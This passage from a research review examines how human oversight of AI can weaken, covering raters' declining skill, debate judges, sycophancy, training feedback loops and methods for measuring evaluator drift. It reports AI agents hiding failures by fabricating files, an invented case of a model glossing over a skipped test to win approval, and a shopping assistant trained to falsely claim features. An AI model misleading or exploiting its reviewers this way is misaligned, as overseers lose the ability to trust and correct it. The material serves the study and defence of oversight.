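A system that adjusts to the expert learns how good that person is only from the cases it sends them, so if it seldom sends any, it can't detect a recovery in their skill. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending cases to check for this. They also warn that human oversight shrinks as the system takes over cases from someone it rates as unreliable, which is dangerous if the system is the one making mistakes. If people lose skill through lack of practice, taking cases away from a declining expert could speed up the decline, much as in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

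### How accuracy can hold steady while corrections disappear

A person's overall accuracy says little about their value as a check on an AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, separate two quantities that it hides. *Opportunity* is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. *Risk* is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. If *H* and *A* are 1 when the people and the AI are correct, and 0 otherwise, then

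$$\text{opportunity} = P(H=1, A=0), \qquad \text{risk} = P(H=0, A=1).$$

They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive answers and factual questions, all chosen to be hard for both people and models. Groups of three unaided raters, deciding by vote, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong 12.7% of the time (the opportunity), and Sonnet was right and the raters wrong 15.5% of the time (the risk). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score 78.0%.

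One form of help, called Top-N, showed raters three possible answers from the model in random order, each with a short justification. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The approximate results per 1,000 items are as follows.

| | Right where the AI is right (653 items) | Right where the AI is wrong (347 items) | Total right |
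|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Raters shown three AI answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers on questions the AI already got right and lost 56 on questions it got wrong. The opportunity dropped from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and the best possible score from combining people's answers with the AI's fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%. A developer tracking only people's total accuracy would see it fall by less than one point.

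A second kind of help divided the task into smaller questions, and on at least one dataset the AI had already answered most of them. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on items that Google's Gemini model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help made raters worse at catching detailed unsafe plans. Unaided groups judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for groups with help. However, help made raters better at approving safe plans. Either a more lenient standard for approval or a weaker ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones could explain this pattern.

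The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the people in each may have differed. On some factual tasks, the version of the model they scored could search the web but the assistant couldn't, so the advice people saw could be wrong where the scored model was right. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is large and agrees with what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people verdicts, but its exact size is uncertain.

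Combining the answers afterwards also recovered little of the possible gain. Across 260 set-ups, the best available rule for choosing between the person and the AI scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of the two was better alone. The confidence scores were too weak a guide to errors, unlike those of the AI that Jain and colleagues used.

### Keeping the AI's answer out of sight

Another approach is to collect the human judgment before anyone sees the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, including cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, the method was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

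It relies entirely on what people can do unaided. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right with probability

$$h^2 + 2h(1-h)a.$$

With an AI that is 85% accurate, the method beats the AI alone only if people are right more than about 70% of the time, and this threshold rises to about 81% with an AI that is 95% accurate. If the AI keeps improving, people whose accuracy stays the same will eventually fall below the threshold. On fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones (51.1% accuracy), the method did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

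The method also has a weakness for oversight. When the AI was wrong, the method's final decisions were about 12 points less accurate than those of people who had received the AI's advice. Advised people who had disagreed with a wrong AI kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the independent tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of such disagreements. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. This tradeoff is good for choosing a diagnosis but worse for catching the AI's mistakes.

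### Knowledge that people have and models lack

In an influential early success for scalable oversight, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. This result may have needed very little human oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people had sent none. They suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest.

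This strategy can beat both partners without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions and the chatbot is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. In general, if the person knows a share *k* of the answers and the chatbot is right on a share *a* of those, the gain over the chatbot alone is

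$$k(1-a).$$

The transcripts are only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear on the reading-comprehension questions, where people had no time to read the whole story and so had little knowledge of their own to use. But if the explanation is right, the benefit shrinks as better models raise *a*, and it shrinks further if people stop learning things that the model doesn't know, which lowers *k*.

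Some of that knowledge should last. An engineer may know that a customer's system breaks every month-end, or why the team abandoned a design that looks sensible on paper. A general model will not have learned either. But people usually learn such things by doing the work, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less about a new library when AI did more of the coding. A newcomer who has only ever reviewed an AI's work may start with a low *k* and have few chances to raise it. The strategy also requires people to recognize which answers they know. That is harder if having a chatbot makes them more confident whether or not it is right, as it did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

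Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75%, people who talked to it scored 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%. In the second, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions from the model. They scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4.

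The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence for someone who lacks the background to recognise one. On the questions the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

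### What debate requires of its judges

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), who support debate, set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* what a developer would have to show to argue that debate had made an AI honest. One condition is that the human judgments used in training have bounded systematic error. They argue that random errors should cancel out during training. They suggest running trial debates and comparing the judges' verdicts with known answers where those exist, but say that nobody knows how low the systematic error must be.

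As with preference labels, a judge's random mistakes matter less than a consistent bias towards a certain kind of argument. Debate can make such a bias more dangerous, because training rewards the debaters for finding and using it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge made the judge more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit it. The paper also cites a theoretical result that systematic errors by judges can let a dishonest debater win, and that juries with varied members might reduce this danger. Such juries will help less if all their members have used the same assistant for years.

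*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, represents the human judge as a function from questions to probabilities of answers. Such a function allows the judge to be inconsistent from one occasion to the next, but not to change over time. Trial debates would have the same limitation, since they measure judges as they were during the trial. Buhl and colleagues list declining human performance through overreliance among the dangers to address, but they do so in an argument about an AI that advises researchers, which is separate from the part about judges.

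Debate may also improve people's judgment only if they already have a minimum level of skill, according to an argument cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). If so, a gradual decline in judges' skill could do little harm at first and a great deal once it fell below that level. No experiment has located such a level for people.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which looks at code and logic problems, gives a more practical condition and recommends finding out whether the judge uses a criticism to verify something or takes the critic's word for it. An engineer who can still trace a bug will check the line the critic points to, but one who can't has to decide which AI sounds more trustworthy without checking their claims against the code. The verdicts might look the same in both cases as long as the better critic happens to be honest.

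The newest human results are encouraging but modest. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge questions about unfamiliar technologies, selecting participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate on the question they had to answer, but did not rise when a single AI argued for one answer. With only about 90 judges in the debate group, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a higher accuracy of 65.3%.

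Each of those people judged only one debate. This prevented earlier debates from influencing later judgments, but the experiment therefore can't show how experience changes a judge. None of the debate experiments described here followed the same judges over months. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers worked for several weeks, but the published analysis compares the two groups rather than each person's early and late answers. A judge who has seen hundreds of debates might learn to recognise the debaters' tricks or might grow used to them. Jain and colleagues' raters improved, which gives some reason to expect learning, but they practised looking up facts, while a debate judge mostly has to weigh arguments.

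## How weaker review can feed back into training

Weaker human review of an AI's work can also affect later models, because developers may train them on the reviewers' judgments. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves an agent's plan because the explanation reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. The next version then writes confident summaries and simple-looking plans that are easy to skim, which gives reviewers even less reason to look closely.

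This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that is no longer good evidence that the work was right. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. They suggest that an agent could learn which problems a reviewer is unlikely to inspect, but this is conjecture.

Some steps in this feedback loop are better supported by evidence than others. Reviewers' attention can drop within a session, but lasting loss of skill is less certain. Developers do train on people's ratings, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any developer trains on approvals of agents' actions. The guides they cite use task completion and user disapproval to evaluate agents rather than to train them. There is good evidence that people favour agreeable answers, and some evidence that AI outputs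 change people's later judgments. No study appears to have followed evaluators and successive models through the whole loop.

An invented example shows how a small drop in attention could reverse what a model learns. Suppose an agent has skipped a test. If it admits this, reviewers approve the work 60% of the time. If it glosses over the gap, careful readers approve 20% of the time and skimmers 95%. When a share *q* of reviews are careful, glossing over the gap wins approval with probability

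$$0.2q + 0.95(1-q),$$

which exceeds 0.6 when *q* is below about 47%. If careful reviews fell from 50% to 45%, training on approvals would switch from favouring the honest account to favouring the misleading one. Whether the problem then kept growing would depend on how much the misleading accounts reduced careful reading, which nobody has measured.

### Agreeable answers and high ratings

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2026) summarises a 2023 analysis of 15,000 human preference judgments, led by the AI researcher Mrinank Sharma. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even when those answers were wrong. When the researchers used reward models trained on such preferences to select answers, sycophancy tended to increase. Agreement is often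 deserved, but rewarding it also encourages an AI to agree with users who are mistaken.

Sycophancy can affect the user in turn. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and increased their trust in the AI and dependence on it. This supports the idea that pleasing outputs can weaken scrutiny, although the study was about personal conflicts, not checking an AI's work.

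In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. An AI classifier graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three at that level, in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. It found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

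The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down over about a year. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. In most of these cases, the transcript showed only that harm was possible. Where it suggested that harm had occurred, users who had taken actions they regretted gave a thumbs up less often than average. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave one more often than average, and people have no reason to mark down a mistake they haven't noticed.

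These users chose to leave ratings, and nobody knows how they would have rated a sounder answer to the same question. The share of worrying interactions rose over the year, as would happen if training rewarded such interactions. But Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

They also tested whether a reward model would encourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited it and had a standard reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of harmful answers changed little when the reward model had more to choose from. Its developers had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not prefer such answers the way users appeared to. Users' approval of a behaviour therefore does not necessarily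 lead a model to adopt it, but this reward model did little to discourage it either.

### How people pick up an AI's bias

An evaluator's standards can move towards an AI's even when the evaluator is paying full attention. Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a small human–AI feedback loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

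Fifty new people then did the task with the network, answering each set before they saw the network's answer, so they could not have been copying it. The share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% when they worked alone to 56.3% when they worked with the network, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no reliable change.

The network exaggerated the original bias because its training labels were so noisy. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on four different sets of labels.

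| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Excess of "sad" in the labels | Excess of "sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with slightly more "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

If the labels carry no information about the faces, a network that has to choose one label will be right most often if it always chooses the more common one. This complicates the argument that random errors average out. Evaluators who lose skill produce noisier labels, and a small shared bias may then have a larger effect on the AI. A reward model may amplify the bias less, because it estimates how strongly people prefer an answer instead of choosing one. But training an AI to seek a high reward can still amplify a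 small preference, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation.

People can learn good judgment from an AI in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's answers. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally strong.

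In a third experiment, participants chose which of six people in photographs was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after viewing pictures of financial managers from the AI image generator Stable Diffusion. Most of those pictures showed white men. Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before viewing them and 38.2% afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no reliable change. The bias persisted once the pictures were out of sight, but the second test came straight after them, and nobody knows how long the bias lasts. Experienced evaluators probably have firmer standards in their own field than these participants had for faces and dots.

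### When an AI's standard becomes a person's own

A lasting change of this kind might be what *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls belief offloading, a form of cognitive offloading. A person forms a belief because of an AI's answer, acts on that belief, and keeps thinking and acting in line with it. In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy groceries, tries the expensive shop it suggests and becomes a regular there, though their own values might have led them to a cheaper one. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Glickman and Sharot showed that AI can shift people's judgments, but they did not show that the new judgments persist, which the definition requires.

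For example, an engineer might come to accept an AI's repetitive code. A developer who trains a model on that engineer's approvals will treat them as human confirmation that such code is acceptable, even though the engineer got that standard from the AI.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model where such double counting could lead. Each person keeps gathering evidence about some unknown quantity. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it partly consists of their own earlier views. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if

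$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

Here λ<sub>1</sub> is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Above the threshold, the group's confidence grows too fast for new evidence to correct it. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

With 100 people, lock-in requires both weights to be only slightly above 0.1. The threshold is this low only if the AI treats the 100 people as separate sources. If it gave each person a weight of 1/100, lock-in would happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, also work against lock-in.

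In one simulation, a language model played the roles of 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. The group's opinions ended up near one extreme on every topic. Language models may be more easily swayed than people, so this is weak evidence about human groups.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for early signs of lock-in among about 167,000 people who used versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages about morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three version upgrades they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. An analysis of individual heavy users was inconclusive (p = 0.07). New versions also differ in more than the human data used to train them, and people who raise a narrower range of ideas with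 a chatbot may not have changed their opinions.

### "Human" labels that come from AI

Developers pay for human labels partly to get judgments independent of AI, but some labelers may be consulting an AI anyway. The newest figures come from surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave online workers a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They judged that 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for at least one written answer.

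Xu and Malkin found no AI use in a group on Prolific that they had asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but led to worse answers. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI.

Older estimates mostly fall between these extremes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. The studies measured AI use differently, so the lower figure for Prolific does not show that use has fallen.

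These figures are all for people writing text, and none measures how often preference annotators consult an AI before choosing between two answers. Annotators have less typing to avoid, since a choice takes one click. But long or technical answers take effort to compare, and the label would look the same whether the annotator had read them or asked a chatbot.

In the earlier example of copied mistakes, the learned preference reversed when evaluators copied a mistaken assistant more than 41% of the time. If annotators copied verdicts as often as these survey respondents used AI, the copying rate would be well below 41% on Prolific and well above it on Mechanical Turk. Using AI to write a survey answer differs from copying its verdict, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the source of the labels could matter.

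Copying also makes it harder to check an AI judge against people. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, annotators are right on 85%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 71% of the questions. If the annotators copy 30% of their labels from the judge, agreement rises to about 80%, although the judge has not improved. A developer who used those labels to correct the judge's bias would be treating some of the judge's mistakes as correct answers.

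### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can make first impressions matter less by asking for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, note that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the AI can make that prediction too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the person would do next and what would follow. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

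They trained some shopping assistants on immediate ratings and others on hindsight ratings. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the options had it, while the other correctly said that none did. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases.

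In a test of the finished assistants, 200 people each used one to choose a product. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether anything they had bought met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
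| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price. The two assistants were about equally popular at first, so a developer could not have told from immediate ratings alone which one was misleading people. This is strong evidence that training on approval can produce an AI that wins approval while serving people badly. However, a language model played the customers during training, so the experiment did not test how feedback from real people would shape the assistants.

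Shopping suits this method because the buyer soon learns whether a television has the right resolution. The consequences of a poor software design may take years to appear, and a simulation can leave out a fault that is missing from its model. Hindsight also helps only if the evaluator recognises that an outcome is bad. In Sharma and colleagues' data, people who regretted their actions gave low ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs did not. Someone whose standards have moved towards the AI's might still approve after seeing the outcome.

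### Replacing human raters with AI

AI feedback avoids several of these problems. An AI judge does not tire over thousands of comparisons or lose a skill through disuse. A developer can also keep an old version and rerun it on the same items years later to check whether a newer judge applies a different standard. People can read and revise the written principles an AI judge follows, whereas a human reviewer's reasons are often hidden. Liang and colleagues cite research in which AI feedback trained models about as well as human feedback did.

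But AI judges can be fooled even though they don't get tired. The simulated customers in the shopping experiments had none of the weaknesses people develop over long hours, yet training on their immediate ratings still taught the assistant to mislead. A judge trained on human preferences can also learn to favour agreeable answers, as people do. Jiao and colleagues argue that written principles can have the same effect, since a principle that favours courteous and amiable replies may reward a model for avoiding disagreement. They would keep AI feedback but base it on principles that reward useful challenge.

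An AI judge's consistency can be a weakness, because a judge that never changes will keep applying the same standard after people have found good reasons to revise it. But if the developer updates the judge using labels from people who have come to share its errors, the new version may keep those errors and appear better supported by human judgment.

Mitchell and colleagues think the move towards AI feedback leaves people less able to correct a model's course. Sharma and colleagues say human feedback is still central to training. The case for AI feedback is strongest where a program or a later result can show that the AI judge was wrong, because the correction then doesn't depend on people whose judgment may have shifted. Where no such test exists, Mitchell and colleagues would trust human approval as a training signal only if developers audit it against independent measures of how well people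 are overseeing the AI. An AI judge needs a similar audit by people who did not get their answers from it.

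## Measuring whether evaluators have changed

The figures an organisation already collects are rarely enough to audit how well its evaluators judge. Approval rates, agreement between evaluators and accuracy with AI help can all hold steady or improve while the evaluators get worse at judging.

### Why the usual figures miss drift

The engineer who caught 80% of faults and rejected 5% of sound changes approved 87.5% of all changes. After becoming more reluctant to reject anything, the engineer approves 93.5%. Approvals would rise by the same amount if the engineer had stayed the same and a better AI produced 20 faulty changes per 1,000 instead of 100. However, the reluctant engineer lets through 44 faulty changes per 1,000, while the unchanged engineer lets through 4. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review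 may be a formality.

Agreement between reviewers can be just as misleading. Two reviewers who start with the engineer's original habits and make mistakes independently agree on 88% of changes. If both become reluctant to reject changes in the same way, their agreement rises to 93%, because they now approve nearly everything. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that raters can agree closely on a biased assessment. It also notes that a strict rater and a lenient one ought to disagree, so low agreement is not always a bad sign.

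Accuracy with AI help mostly reflects the AI if the AI is good. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, analyse job tests in which candidates may use an AI, and their reasoning also fits evaluators. Suppose that a person can do the human part of a task with probability *F*, and otherwise hands in the AI's own answer, which is right with probability *c*. The chance of a right answer is then

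$$P = c + (1-c)F.$$

If *c* is 0.9 and *F* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the person loses two fifths of their ability, but their score with AI drops only from 95% to 93%. Peh and colleagues show that allowing AI multiplies the information a question gives about the person by 1 − *c*/*P*. This factor is about 0.05 at the starting values, so a tester would need about 19 questions with AI to learn as much as from one without it. The value of *c* also changes with each new model, which makes assisted scores from different years hard to compare.

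### Testing the same people with and without the checker

Gan and Gan propose a more direct test. The organisation first decides which kind of error matters and what information reviewers would still have if the automated checker failed. It then collects cases that the reviewers have not seen and someone else has judged independently. Each reviewer judges some of these cases with the checker and comparable ones without it. The tester counts false alarms as well as missed faults, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

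Their worked example uses the intermediate checker from their simulation, and reviewers reject 5% of sound work in both conditions. They catch 50.0% of faults alone and 91.1% with the checker, so

$$d'_{\text{alone}} = z(0.500) - z(0.05) = 1.645, \qquad d'_{\text{with checker}} = z(0.911) - z(0.05) \approx 2.993.$$

Gan and Gan's model adds up evidence in squared units, so the next step is to square both figures.

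| | Faults caught | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Added by the checker | | | 6.25 |

People with no training for the task would score 0.25 in squared units. Subtracting that leaves 2.46 for the reviewers' own skill, which is the number to track over the years.

Gan and Gan would also score the checker alone on the same cases. Suppose its squared d′ were 9, but it added only 6.25 to the reviewers' score. The reviewers and the checker might be relying on the same evidence, or the reviewers might be using the checker's findings poorly, for example by deferring to its verdict. (Some loss is normal if the checker gives only a pass or a fail.) If the checker added more than its own score, the people and the tool would be complements. Repeating the checker's test on current work could also reveal that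 it had stopped catching some faults without anyone noticing.

Gan and Gan present the protocol as an unvalidated proposal. The protocol assumes that the evidence varies as much for sound work as for faulty work, which a tester would need to check.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases gives this d′ a standard error of about 0.25, according to Gan and Gan. A reviewer whose true d′ is 1.645 could easily score 1.4 or 1.9. Adding clean cases reduces the error most, because 100 of them produce only about five false alarms. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

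A small loss of skill is hard to detect through this much noise. If skill faded by 15% a year, as it does per period in Gan and Gan's simulation, the reviewers' d′ would fall from 1.645 to about 1.53 in the first year, and they would catch 45% of faults instead of 50%. Both the earlier and later tests contain error, so with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases in each, the standard error of the change is about 0.35, three times the loss. Two such tests of a single reviewer would reliably detect only a drop as large as from 50% of faults caught to about 16%. For an 80% chance of detecting the first-year loss, each test would need about 7,000 faulty and 7,000 clean cases.

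Fifty reviewers could supply the larger number by judging about 140 cases of each kind per test. The result would describe the group, not any one person, and it would be less precise if some people lost much more skill than others. Waiting also makes a loss easier to detect. After five years of decline at the same rate, about 400 cases of each kind would be enough, but by then the reviewers would be catching only 31% of faults.

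Noise in test scores can also make skill seem to fade faster than it does. If researchers predict each score from the one before, random error in the earlier score weakens the relationship between the two, which looks like forgetting. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using one half to correct for the noise in the other.

### How educational testing tracks its raters

Exam organisations have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To compare this year's essays with those from several years ago, they must know whether scorers have become harsher or more lenient, a change that researchers call rater drift.

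The usual way to check whether evaluators have changed is trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes this as rescoring responses from an earlier occasion at a later one. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American school pupils, mixes responses that earlier scorers have already marked into current scorers' work. An item kept and reused in this way is called an anchor item. NAEP supervisors also reread about 5% of each scorer's output.

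The choice of anchors can create the appearance of drift. Suppose reviewers with the engineer's original habits reject 12.5% of changes. Two years later, their organisation asks them to judge a sample of those changes again, half of which they had approved and half rejected. This time they reject 30% of the sample, down from 50%. Reviewers who had not changed would produce the same apparently large shift towards leniency, because over a third of the original rejections were false alarms and they would approve most of those on a second reading.

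Reweighting the items to their original proportions restores the expected rejection rate of 12.5%. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that both exact agreement and a standard significance test can mislead in trend scoring. They corrected the expected values of both by reweighting, but warn that the usual significance thresholds may still not apply.

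### Rating models with a time term

Trend scoring shows whether scores have shifted on average. To estimate how harsh each rater is, testing researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 people had scored AI-written and other summaries from 1 to 7. The model describes the odds that rater *j* gives summary *n* a score of *k* and not *k* − 1 on quality *i*, such as accuracy or coherence:

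$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

Here θ is how good the summary is, δ is how hard it is to score well on the quality being rated, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how readily the rater uses each step of the scale. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and adjusting for such differences changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. The method only works if raters score some of the same summaries, because otherwise low scores could mean either that the rater was harsh or that the summaries were poor.

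Severity has no date in this formula, so a rater who became harsher would just receive an average. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets it move. Each rater's severity β at time *t* starts from its previous value and changes by a random amount:

$$\beta_{r,t} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\, \sigma_r).$$

A large σ means the rater's severity changes a lot between periods. Each estimate draws on the previous one, so the model needs less data than one that estimates each day separately.

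Uto tested this on 134 student essays, which ten ordinary raters scored in random order over four days. Five more raters followed special instructions, and three of them were told to change their severity as they went. The model recovered all three patterns. For a rater told to get harsher each day, estimated severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32, on a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of about 1. Most of the ordinary raters were stable, but one became more lenient over the first three days without being told to.

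These raters' drift was deliberate, took place over days, and affected only their severity. Severity resembles the decision criterion, so a model that tracks only severity could miss a loss of sensitivity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that even models that let raters differ in consistency usually assume each rater's consistency does not depend on scoring order.

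Uto's design could also reveal a shift that affected all the raters, because every rater scored every essay, and one might judge an essay on the first day while another judged it on the fourth. AI evaluation usually lacks this advantage because evaluators mostly judge a model's outputs while the model is new. If scores rise the following year, the outputs may be better or the raters more lenient, and a time term cannot separate the two unless the raters also judge some old outputs.

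### Anchors for preference data

A developer could adapt this method by storing several hundred pairs of answers and mixing some of them into each month's comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula would then need terms that vary by evaluator *j* and time *t*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_{j,t}(r_A - r_B) + b_{j,t}(x_A - x_B)\big).$$

Here *x* could be the length of each answer and *b* the extra weight the evaluator gives to length. The stored answers never change, so any lasting change in people's choices must come from the evaluators or their working conditions. A lower β moves choices on all pairs closer to 50–50, while a higher *b* makes evaluators more likely to choose the longer answer, even when it is worse.

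This would not show whether evaluators had come to value length or had stopped noticing padding. Asking them to mark the errors in each answer, as well as choose the better answer, would help tell these apart. An evaluator who marks an error and still prefers that answer has probably changed their priorities or criterion, while one who no longer marks it may have lost skill.

Detecting a change in evaluators also takes many judgments. If evaluators chose the better answer in 80% of anchor pairs in January, detecting a fall to 75% by December would take about 1,100 independent judgments in each of those two months. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated how many raters and tasks two exams must share for their scores to be comparable. Two shared raters and two shared tasks were enough for 100 examinees if every rater scored everything.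 With 1,000 examinees, 20 raters and only two raters per piece of work, the exams had to share about 12 raters and tasks in total. Preference data often has only one label per comparison, so it would probably need more shared raters and tasks.

In the same simulations, when some of the shared raters and tasks changed slightly at random, the exams needed one or two more of them in common. This suggests that minor random changes are manageable, but not that the method can handle raters who all drift in the same direction. Stored outputs are therefore safer anchors than long-serving evaluators, whose stability is being tested.

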